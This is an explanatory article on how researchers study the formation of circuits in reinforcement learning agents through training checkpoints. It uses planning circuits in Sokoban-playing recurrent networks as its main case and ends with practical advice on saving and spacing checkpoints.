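# How circuits form in a reinforcement learning agent: studying training through checkpoints

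## Background: agents, circuits and checkpoints

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a board game or a conversation, and receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In most current research the agent is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the environment and the reward, but not the computation the network learns to perform. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find that computation by examining the network's internals.

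A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Once researchers understand how the finished agent makes a certain decision, they can load earlier checkpoints and see whether the same mechanism is partly formed or missing. Many of the best-known results of this kind come from language models, which learn to predict text in a fixed dataset. Agents are harder to study this way because they produce their own training data.

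### How an agent learns

A two-move puzzle illustrates the basic terms. One play of the puzzle from start to finish is called an episode. The agent starts in a room with a key and a side exit. Leaving by the exit earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Picking up the key brings the agent to a chest with four locks. The key always fits the red lock, and opening that lock earns a reward of 1. Trying any other lock ends the episode with no reward.

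In the standard terms, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the room and the chest are states, and picking up the key or trying a lock is an action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Researchers often discount later rewards, which favours quick solutions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent fifteen steps away and 0.84 to one seventeen steps away. The two-move puzzle is too short for discounting to matter.

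Suppose the untrained agent takes the key half the time and then picks a lock at random. The value of the starting state under this policy is the expected return from there, 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375. The agent's prediction of this value is called the value estimate. The best possible policy has an expected return of 1, so the agent's regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return and the expected return of its current policy, is 0.625.

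Policy-gradient methods improve the policy directly. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm compares the return that followed with the value estimate for that state. It then shifts the weights slightly so that actions which did better than predicted become more probable and actions which did worse become less so. Then the agent plays a fresh batch. As a formula:

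θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α · mean[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θₖ stands for the weights after k updates, and α is the step size. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. A(s, a) is the advantage, which is the expected return after taking a, minus the value of s. The mean runs over the actions in the batch. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, the chapter on policy optimization, explains that subtracting the value leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. The exact value is unknown in practice, so a second network usually learns to predict it while the policy trains.

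### What researchers look for inside the network

To turn a state into an action, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept. For example, an agent trained on the key puzzle might have activations that are large along a particular direction whenever it holds the key, and pushing the activations along that direction would make it head for the chest.

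A circuit is a set of the network's parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. For example, a circuit might combine "key in hand" with "red lock on the left" and raise the probability of moving left.

One tool researchers use is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from the network's activations. For example, a probe might predict from one layer's activations whether the agent is holding the key. Accurate predictions show that the information is present in that layer, but the agent may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the network.

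Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the agent stops finding the red lock when a researcher zeroes one channel, it needed that channel. Activation patching is more delicate. It replaces a part's activations with those from another input and measures how much the output changes. A researcher could run the agent at the chest with the key, replace one channel's activations with those from the same scene without the key, and check whether the probability of trying the red lock drops sharply.

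Ablation mostly tests whether a circuit is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues report that real circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small, and that they typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Any study of an agent's training therefore starts from an incomplete account of the finished agent.

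### Nanda's problem

In December 2022, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who works mainly on language models, began a series of posts called *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In Problem 8.20, from the post on reinforcement learning, Nanda suggests that people who already understand something about a fully trained agent "try to extend this understanding to study it during training." Later work on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban links to the post.

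Nanda advises researchers to understand the final agent before turning to earlier checkpoints. They should understand it well enough to be confident about the behaviour in question, though not necessarily completely, and reduce that understanding to a few patterns or metrics. This is partly because a thorough analysis takes weeks and a run may have hundreds of checkpoints, so most of them will get only a quick automated measurement. Nanda is willing to trust such crude measurements if they agree with more rigorous methods on the final model, which requires someone to have analysed that model rigorously.

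As a first step, he suggests picking one intermediate checkpoint, rerunning the whole analysis on it, and noting which results still hold. This is useful because a metric can fail on an early checkpoint either because the circuit doesn't exist yet or because it exists in another form. Barez and colleagues point out that checkpoints can encode the same feature along different directions, so that a probe from one checkpoint degrades on another, and that the parts that implement an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. A curve of one metric over training looks the same in both cases, but rerunning the full analysis at one or two points along the curve can distinguish them.

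However, a metric built around the final circuit will miss a circuit that formed early, helped the agent and then disappeared.

Researchers disagree about how much training history matters. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda described the core of the field as understanding a single checkpoint, though he conceded that leftovers of early training, which he called "vestigial organs", might make no sense without the history. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that most circuit research describes what one set of weights computes, and that a science of AI has to explain why training produced that computation, so that the explanation carries over to other models from the same process. Which view is right depends on the goal, because the history is optional for auditing one finished agent, but there is little other evidence for predicting or changing what the next run will produce.

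### Why agents are harder to follow than classifiers

In supervised learning, the network trains on examples labeled with correct answers, and the examples stay the same whatever the network does. If a network learned the key puzzle from recordings of an expert, "take the key" would be the correct answer in the first room throughout training.

At first, taking the key lowers the agent's expected reward. If the agent takes the key with probability p and then chooses the red lock with probability q, its expected reward is pq + 0.5(1 − p), which has slope q − 0.5 with respect to p. While q is below one half, the side exit gives a higher expected reward, and training pushes the agent away from the key. With the starting numbers above, the advantage of taking the key is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. If q were 0.9 and nothing else had changed, the advantage would be 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2. The state and action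 are the same in both cases, but the update has the opposite sign because the agent is now more likely to choose the red lock next.

The training data also change. The slope with respect to q is p, because the agent practises on the locks only when it has taken the key. So as training lowers p, the agent gets less of the practice that would make the key worth taking. If q eventually passes one half, p starts to rise. A researcher who compared checkpoints would see the habit of taking the key weaken before it strengthened, and could easily mistake the weakening for forgetting.

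Learning is even harder in longer puzzles. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) studies a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. It shows that if the agent gives the correct action a probability below one quarter in every state, then for long chains the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy is very far from optimal. With such a small gradient, the checkpoints may barely differ for a long stretch of training. Policy gradient can also fail on small problems. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with just two states where it can get stuck on a bad policy even though the agent can represent the best one.

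Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, isolated the effect of self-generated data in an even smaller setting. Their agent faced two situations, each requiring a single choice between two actions, one of which earned a reward. If J is the probability of acting correctly in a situation, the learning signal for that situation scales with J(1 − J) under reinforcement learning and with 1 − J under supervised learning. At J = 0.1, these factors are 0.09 for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for supervised learning. The extra factor of J arises because an agent that rarely tries the right action rarely gets to learn from it. When the two situations also shared a weight, so that progress on one set back the other, the agent tended to master one, plateau, and then slowly master the other. The supervised version had the same conflict but did not plateau.

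When skills appear one after another across checkpoints, the later ones do not necessarily build on the earlier ones. In this example, the two skills appeared in sequence even though neither helped with the other.

Researchers who study language models can follow training by looking for bumps in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Policy-gradient code also minimises something programmers call a loss, but OpenAI warns that it does not track performance, even on average. The average return does measure performance, but it reflects both changes in the network and changes in where the agent goes. A channel that responds to a held key will appear inactive in an agent that never picks one up, however well formed the channel is. To separate the two kinds of change, a researcher has to show every checkpoint the same situations.

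### When, how fast, in what order, and why

A checkpoint study may show when a circuit appears, how fast it forms, whether it forms before or after other circuits and skills, and why it forms. Induction heads, the most thoroughly studied case, show how much the evidence for these four kinds of finding can differ. They are components of language models that continue repeated sequences. If "A B C" appeared earlier in the text and "A B" appears again, they help the model predict C. The results below are from the survey by Barez and colleagues.

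In the models that Olsson and colleagues examined, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text. Such a date depends on whether one measures the circuit or the behaviour it produces. Small networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) first memorise their training examples and much later, quite suddenly, start to get new ones right. The circuit for the general solution has been growing all along, so measuring the circuit gives an earlier date than measuring the behaviour.

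The speed of a change is easier to misjudge. A score that counts only exact answers can jump while the underlying probabilities rise smoothly. In the key puzzle, a researcher who recorded only the agent's most probable first move would see a sudden switch as p crossed one half. Even a real jump in behaviour doesn't imply a jump in any single part. In controlled experiments, Singh and colleagues found that many heads developed gradually and the sharp transition came from their sum.

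The order in which two changes appear during training is stronger evidence that one led to the other when the gap between them is clear and recurs in other runs. Chen and colleagues found that language models developed attention patterns matching the grammar of a sentence before they improved on a grammar test. This sequence suggests, but doesn't establish, that the patterns made the improvement possible. For agents, the staircase in Schaul's example is a reason to doubt this kind of inference.

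To learn why a circuit formed, researchers generally have to change the training. Ablating the induction heads of a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on them. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make these heads easier to form. Single-layer models then developed an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models developed it earlier. A forked run takes less compute. The researcher starts two or more continuations from one checkpoint, changes a single factor between them, and compares the results.

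The key puzzle is simple enough that we can predict the result of such an experiment. If the agent begins to favour the key because it has become good at the locks, its probability of taking the key should stop falling and start rising when q passes the value of the side exit. If we cut the exit's reward from 0.5 to 0.2 and restart from the untrained agent, whose q is already 0.25, the early dip should disappear and the probability of taking the key should rise from the first update.

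## Choose an agent and explain it in its trained form

Two probabilities describe everything the agent in the key puzzle can do, so we can follow its training without examining its network. A checkpoint study is worthwhile when the agent has learned something less obvious, and feasible when the network is small enough for someone to work out how the trained agent does it.

### What makes an agent suitable

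In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda advises starting with discrete states and actions, ideally in an environment where the current state contains everything the agent needs to know. Discrete states make it easy to construct two nearly identical situations that call for different actions, such as the same maze with and without one wall. Most of what the network computes is the same in both, so the differences in its activations point to the circuit behind the choice.

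The task should also take several steps of reasoning. Nanda thinks Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, is probably too trivial, as is any task that an agent can solve by memorising a fixed series of moves. He recommends using the smallest network that works, which may be much smaller than the one in the original paper. For example, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an agent that collects keys and opens doors to reach a gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers instead of the usual fifteen so that they would have less to analyse.

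The training code should produce exactly the same run whenever it starts from the same seed. A researcher who finds an interesting change between two checkpoints can then repeat the run and save more checkpoints between them.

Training on varied levels also seems to make an agent easier to interpret. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Some agents saw only 100 different levels and others up to 100,000. Two researchers judged how many of eight features in each network made sense, for example because they responded consistently to one kind of object. On average, they could interpret 20% of the features in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that varied training leads to interpretable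 features "highly unproven". Still, using a level generator is an easy precaution, because an agent that has memorised 100 levels has little need to learn a general method.

### Networks that researchers have already opened up

The CoinRun agent is convenient to study because it has no memory and chooses each action from a single image. Hilton and colleagues found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws in the third of its five convolutional layers, then edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The edited agent hit a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. When the buzzsaws were made invisible instead, the unedited agent failed by hitting one in 32.2% of levels, so the edited network must still have other ways of detecting them. This analysis explains what the agent recognises much better than how it decides what to do.

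*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studies an agent with 3.5 million weights that looks for cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, and when it is somewhere else the agent sometimes goes to the corner anyway. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze. The agent's most probable action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a spot the researchers chose. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any of these edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking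 circuits that nobody has found.

Chess requires far more reasoning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network in the open-source program Leela Chess Zero processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how it does so depends strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override this look-ahead. Someone who used Leela's moves to estimate when the look-ahead circuit formed could therefore be wrong.

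Sokoban is a good compromise because the puzzle requires planning, its states and actions are discrete, and a network with 1.29 million weights plays it well. In a 2022 list of problems, Nanda suggested interpreting a small agent of this type, and researchers have since explained one in more detail than any of the networks above.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player walks on a grid of floor and wall squares and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so one bad push, such as moving a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The agents below all trained on Boxoban, a public collection of generated levels with four boxes and four targets each.

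In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used the game to test whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in planner. Their agents are model-free, meaning they get no simulator of the game and no search procedure for choosing moves. The network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(3,3) has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs them three times before every move.

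A convolutional layer computes each square's new activations from the old activations on that square and its neighbours, using the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. With a 3×3 kernel, information travels one square per application. A recurrent layer keeps its activations and uses them again on the next run. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. The network runs three ticks per move, so it performs nine layers of computation, starting from what it computed on earlier moves.

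After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen test levels, and the next best network solved 96%. After 20 million steps, the gap had been 80% to 14%. The trained agent does better if researchers make it stand still for a few moves before it starts. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that it often gives itself this extra time by walking in circles early in a level.

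A year later, an overlapping team took that same network apart. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, began by simplifying its equations. Each layer computes

c = f · c_old + i · j  and  h = o · tanh(c)

Here h is the grid of activations that the layer passes on, and c is a second, internal memory. The gates i, j, f and o are grids that the layer computes by applying kernels to the observation, the previous layer's output and its own previous h. When the team replaced f with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by only 2.7%. Doing the same to c lowered it by 21.3%, and doing it to h or any other gate left the agent unable to solve any level. So h is approximately o · tanh(μ + i · j), where μ is a constant. Most of what the agent remembers passes through the kernels that read the previous h, so those are the weights to study.

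### A plan stored as a map

Each layer has 32 channels, which makes 96 in all. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every one and sorted them by what makes them active.

| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in a particular direction | 10 |
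| Combined path | Planned movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No clear pattern | 21 |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. Suppose the agent is going to push a box down two squares and then right two squares. A box-down channel will be active on the first two squares of the route, and a box-right channel on the next two. Anyone who lays these channels over the board can read the plan as a trail of arrows. (The channels are often a square or two out of line with the board, so the researchers had to work out each channel's offset first.)

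This system has a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate channels for the short term, up to about ten moves ahead, and the long term, from about ten to fifty. A long-term channel stores the later push while the short-term channel for the earlier push suppresses the short-term channel for the later one. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the suppression ends and the later push moves into its short-term channel.

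The agent-movement channels begin turning the plan into a move by copying the box plan, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. They also compute the agent's path to the box. Four of the next-action channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square, and another four spread that move across the whole board, where the network's output layers read it. Nanda suggests dividing any network into sensory, analytical and motor parts, and this network divides quite neatly in that way.

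### Building and pruning the plan

Kernels that respond to the picture of the board start the plan by activating a few squares in the path channels around the agent, the boxes and the targets. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these path fragments.

As a simplified example, suppose a box-right channel has a value of 1 on one square and 0 on the rest of the row, and its kernel puts a weight of 0.9 on the left-hand neighbour. One application gives the next square to the right a value of 0.9, and a second gives the square beyond it 0.81. The fragment has grown in the direction a push would move the box. A mirror-image kernel extends fragments the other way, from a target back towards a box, so the two halves of a route can meet. Other kernels handle turns, for example by passing activation from a box-right channel to a box-down channel. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than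 those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

The example also suggests that a plan might fade on a big board, since its value shrinks at every square. The agent trained on 10×10 levels, and on a 40×40 level its plan does fade after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, and the agent could then solve the level. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. Changing these particular weights had the predicted effect, which is good evidence for the explanation, especially as scaling up all the weights in the network didn't work as well.

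Fragments stop extending at walls and targets, which contribute negative values to the path channels and cancel the activation that would otherwise spill over them. The same negative values let the network abandon a bad route. The extension kernels carry negative values along a path as well as positive ones, so a negative value at a dead end travels back along the route and weakens it square by square.

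The researchers followed this on a 20×20 level. The plan extended back from the target to a junction and continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back towards the junction until the other branch, which led to the box, became stronger. When the researchers forced the activation there to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall.

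Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because those channels also use negative values for other purposes, including choosing between routes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by filtering out those cases, so the account of pruning is better supported for long-term plans.

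### One box with two equally good routes

If a box's target is below it and to the right, the agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are the same length.

By the network's second tick, fragments of both routes are visible. On the box's square, the box-down and box-right channels have similar values. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels lengthen both routes from both ends. If nothing else happened, the agent would have two complete plans and no way to choose between them.

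The choice comes from the kernels that connect the short-term box channels to each other. Each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others on the same square, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. A small calculation with invented weights shows why a slight lead is enough. Let d and r be the values of box-down and box-right on the box's square. At each update, let each channel keep 1.2 times its own value and lose 0.6 times the other's:

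d_new = 1.2d − 0.6r  and  r_new = 1.2r − 0.6d

Subtracting one equation from the other gives d_new − r_new = 1.8(d − r), so the gap grows by 80% each time. Starting from d = 0.52 and r = 0.48, the values become 0.34 and 0.26, then 0.24 and 0.12, then 0.22 and −0.01, by which point the right-hand route has gone. In the real network, the observation and the extension kernels keep adding activation, so the stronger route doesn't fade in the same way.

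In the example that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, box-down won by the sixth tick, at the end of the second move. It won because this network's box-down channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its box-right channels do. The reward doesn't favor either direction, so the bias is probably an accident of this training run. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

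When one route is shorter, the agent usually takes it because its two halves meet sooner. Longer routes don't have lower activations, even though each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. To test whether the timing matters, the researchers started the network with two half-built plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. When they left the longer plan three squares short and the shorter plan two squares short, it took the shorter route.

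A researcher who assumed that the network stores the length of each route might search every training checkpoint for that number and conclude that the preference for short routes never formed.

### How strong is the evidence?

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute their values from the current observation. The channels could still take part in the current move, but they couldn't carry a plan over from the last one. This cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6% when done to all 59 path channels, compared with 10.5% when done to the 37 other channels.

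Part of that difference could come from erasing more channels. To control for this, the team erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the same number of other channels. Erasing those other channels did lower the solve rate by 10.5%, so they also store something useful between moves.

The team then edited the channels to see whether this changed what the agent did next. They tried this at 10,000 moments of play and counted a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions they aimed for. Editing the next-action channels worked at least 98.9% of the time, as one would expect so close to the output. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time.

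The comparable figures for probes are 82.5% for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement, from a 2024 paper in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on the same network and edited its activations along the directions the probes had learned. The advantage of using channels is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the agent's own movement. The 53.2% is probably an underestimate, because it includes moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the agent-movement channels don't affect the next move at those moments.

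The probe figures are also best cases, because the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked. Averaged over single attempts, the probes succeeded 49.3% of the time for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. Yet the agent-movement probe predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%. (F1 combines how many cases a probe finds with how often it is right.) Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) attributed this to the probes spreading their weight over both path channels and other channels that merely correlate with them. If they are right, a probe can find information in a checkpoint and still point to the wrong part of the network.

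Finally, the team looked at four more networks trained from different seeds. All of them had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. A channel's role varies between networks, so the researchers had to identify each channel by what it predicts. Their automatic method agreed only moderately with their hand labels for the first network, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and agent channels.

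### Steering a second agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) approached the same question in the opposite order, first guessing what a planning agent would need to represent and then using probes to look for it. They chose two concepts, each of which labels every square on the board as up, down, left, right or never.

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again in the episode.
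- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't push one off it again.

Both concepts describe the agent's own future behaviour, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode. For each layer, they trained a small probe to predict a square's label from the 32 activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network stores the information about a square at that square.

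Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent plans with a list of actions to take one, two or three moves from now. Probes for such a list did only slightly better than the baseline, even when given a whole layer's activations. The agent seems to store its plan as a map rather than as a list of actions by time step, which fits what Taufeeque's team found in the other network.

Bush and colleagues next tried to make the agent follow a plan it wouldn't normally choose. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activations. At the start of the long route, they added the direction that led along it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they did the same with directions from random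 probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for the agent's path are higher, but the box result in layer 3 is more convincing because random directions in that layer hardly ever changed the box's route. Random probes for the agent's path succeeded about 30% of the time on average, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some random directions must have diverted the agent quite often. This may be because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. Consistent with this, when the researchers left the short route alone and edited only the long one, success fell much more for the agent's path than for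 the box's route.

A further experiment shows that these edits can also improve the agent's play. In 200 levels designed for the test, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent does this every time and solves none of the levels, though it solves most of them if it is made to stand still first, which gives it extra time to compute. Adding the direction for "push this box the other way" or "step into the corridor" lets it solve levels without the extra time, although how well this works depends on the layer.

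### Two agents, and a dispute about search

These results come from different networks, so they don't describe a single "Sokoban agent". Bush's team trained theirs for 250 million steps on 8×8 symbolic boards, with a code for the contents of each square. Taufeeque's team trained theirs for 2 billion steps on 10×10 images, in which the outer squares are always walls. Bush's team probed the internal memory c, while the path channels are in h. In the steering tests, Bush's team changed whole routes in handmade levels, and Taufeeque's team changed single moves in generated ones. The 80.6% and the 86.3% therefore measure different things.

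The two studies give the same general picture, in which each network keeps a map of future pushes and extends it forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Two teams found this with different methods in separately trained agents, which makes it more believable than either study could alone. But we can't assume that an event in training, such as the plan's first appearance, happens at the same point in both agents.

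Researchers have disagreed about whether to call this process search. Bush and colleagues describe it as a parallel search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, after their probes found no representation of each plan's value. In 2025, after reading the kernels, they described routes that compete on the strength of their activations, and compared those activations to an internal value function. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. But the earlier probes also missed a mechanism that was there, so a failed probe on an early checkpoint is weak evidence that a circuit is missing.

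### When to start on the checkpoints

Much about this agent is still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can alter the plan for no apparent reason. The agent also has 21 channels with no label. Bush and colleagues found oddities in their agent too. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes changed its plan and sometimes kept the old one.

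None of this has to delay a checkpoint study, because Nanda's standard applies only to the behaviour being studied, and the choice between two routes for one box meets it. Researchers know which channels compete and which kernels connect them, and they have shown that cutting those kernels leaves both routes active. They can also quantify the result by comparing how strongly each direction reinforces itself with how strongly it suppresses the others. A program can compute this comparison from any checkpoint's weights, provided that the channels have the same functions there as in the finished agent.

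The map of future pushes also qualifies. Researchers can measure how accurately a probe reads it, and steering experiments have shown that the finished agent acts on it. The agent's habit of switching between boxes doesn't qualify yet. Counting the switches at every checkpoint would only show when the behaviour appeared, because nobody yet knows which part of the network produces it.

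## Save the training run and fix the test states

Once researchers know which mechanism to look for, it helps to plan before training starts which checkpoints to save, because a second run from the same seed may go differently.

### What to put in a checkpoint

The weights are enough to run an old version of the agent, probe it and ablate its parts, but not to restart training from that point.

| What to save | What it allows later |
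|---|---|
| Weights | Running, probing and editing the agent as it was |
| Optimiser state and step count | Continuing the training smoothly |
| State of the random-number generators | Making the same random choices after a restart |
| Unfinished games and the agent's memory | Resuming episodes in the middle |
| A sample of recent experience | Seeing what the agent was learning from |
| Replay buffer, if there is one | Continuing with the same mix of old and new experience |
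| Settings and code version | Rebuilding the network and its environment |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses both to set the size of the next change. In the Sokoban run of Taufeeque and colleagues, the slower average covers roughly the last 100 updates, or about 500,000 steps of play, so restarting with empty averages disturbs the first stretch of new training. The step count matters because the learning rate, the α in the policy-gradient formula, often changes on a schedule. In this run it fell linearly from 0.0004 to 0.000004, so restarting halfway through with the count at zero would double it from about 0.0002 to 0.0004.

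The seed fixes the random choices from the beginning of a run. To restart in the middle, a researcher also needs the current state of each random-number generator. These details matter most for forked runs, since a faulty restart could delay the change that the fork is meant to test. A sensible precaution is to continue one fork unchanged and check that it follows the original learning curve.

Experience in Sokoban takes little space to store. The game is deterministic, so the level number and the list of moves are enough to reconstruct every board. Rerunning the checkpoint would produce similar episodes, but not the ones used for the next updates.

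Some algorithms, such as deep Q-learning, also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they draw training examples at random. If a researcher restarts with an empty buffer, the agent trains only on its recent play. A buffer of a million Sokoban images at 300 bytes each takes up 300 MB, about twenty times as much as the network and its optimiser state, so it makes sense to save the buffer only at likely restart points.

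### Why the same seed can give a different run

Computers round when they add, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of threads, and some of its routines add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. Two runs with the same seed can therefore compute slightly different gradients.

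In reinforcement learning, such a difference can soon change the training data. Suppose the agent in the key puzzle takes the key if its probability of doing so is above a random number, and that number is 0.5. In a run where the probability is 0.5000001, the agent takes the key. In a run where it is 0.4999999, the agent leaves by the side exit, and from then on the two runs learn from different episodes.

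Parallel actors can make this worse. An actor is a copy of the agent that plays games to supply training data, and Taufeeque and colleagues ran 256 at once. In some systems, each actor fetches the newest weights whenever it finishes a batch, so a brief delay on one machine changes which weights are used for which moves. In the Sokoban run, every actor used the weights from the previous update, which removes that dependence on timing. An exact restart then also needs those previous weights or the batch generated with them. The team based its code on Cleanba, a platform built for reproducible distributed training.

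A quick way to check whether a training run can be reproduced is to run the first million steps twice and compare the final weights bit by bit. If they match, a few checkpoints are probably enough at first, provided any rerun uses the same hardware and software. If they don't match, deterministic settings may help, though they usually slow training. If the weights still differ, a repeat is a new run in which the circuit may form earlier or later, so the first run needs dense checkpoints from the start.

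### How far apart to save checkpoints

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss a change. The Sokoban run lasted 2,000 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the winner-takes-all structure, which settles the choice between two routes, formed between 10 and 19 million steps. Forty evenly spaced checkpoints would give one every 50 million steps. The first would already contain the structure, so none would show how it formed.

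Doubling the interval works better. Checkpoints at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million steps, and so on up to 1,024 million, plus the final one, make twelve. The checkpoint at 8 million falls before the change, the one at 16 million during it and the one at 32 million after it. These checkpoints locate the change but show little of its shape. Having even one during the change is partly luck, since doubling from 1.2 million would give checkpoints at 9.6 and 19.2 million, just before and just after it.

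The solution is to follow a coarse pass with a dense one. Saving a checkpoint every million steps between 8 and 32 million adds 22 checkpoints, so that ten fall between 10 and 19 million. The total is 34, still fewer than forty.

A researcher who can't repeat the run has to choose a dense enough schedule at the first attempt. Suppose a change lasts from step a to step b, and each checkpoint comes at r times the step number of the one before. At least k checkpoints are certain to fall inside the change if

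rᵏ ≤ b / a

Here b/a is 1.9, so five checkpoints require r to be about 1.14. Covering the run from 1 million to 2,000 million steps at that ratio takes about 60 checkpoints.

Bush and colleagues instead studied checkpoints taken every million steps for the first 50 million steps of a 250-million-step run. A change lasting 9 million steps would span nine or ten checkpoints anywhere in that period. But the period covers only a fifth of the training. Their probes did somewhat better on the finished agent than at 50 million steps, so part of the improvement came later. In the longer run of Taufeeque and colleagues, the benefit of extra thinking time grew mostly in the first 70 million steps but kept growing until about 200 million. A few widely spaced checkpoints after the closely spaced ones would cover slow changes like these.

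The number of updates also limits how much detail extra checkpoints can add. Each update in that run used 5,120 steps of play, so a million steps contain only about 195 updates.

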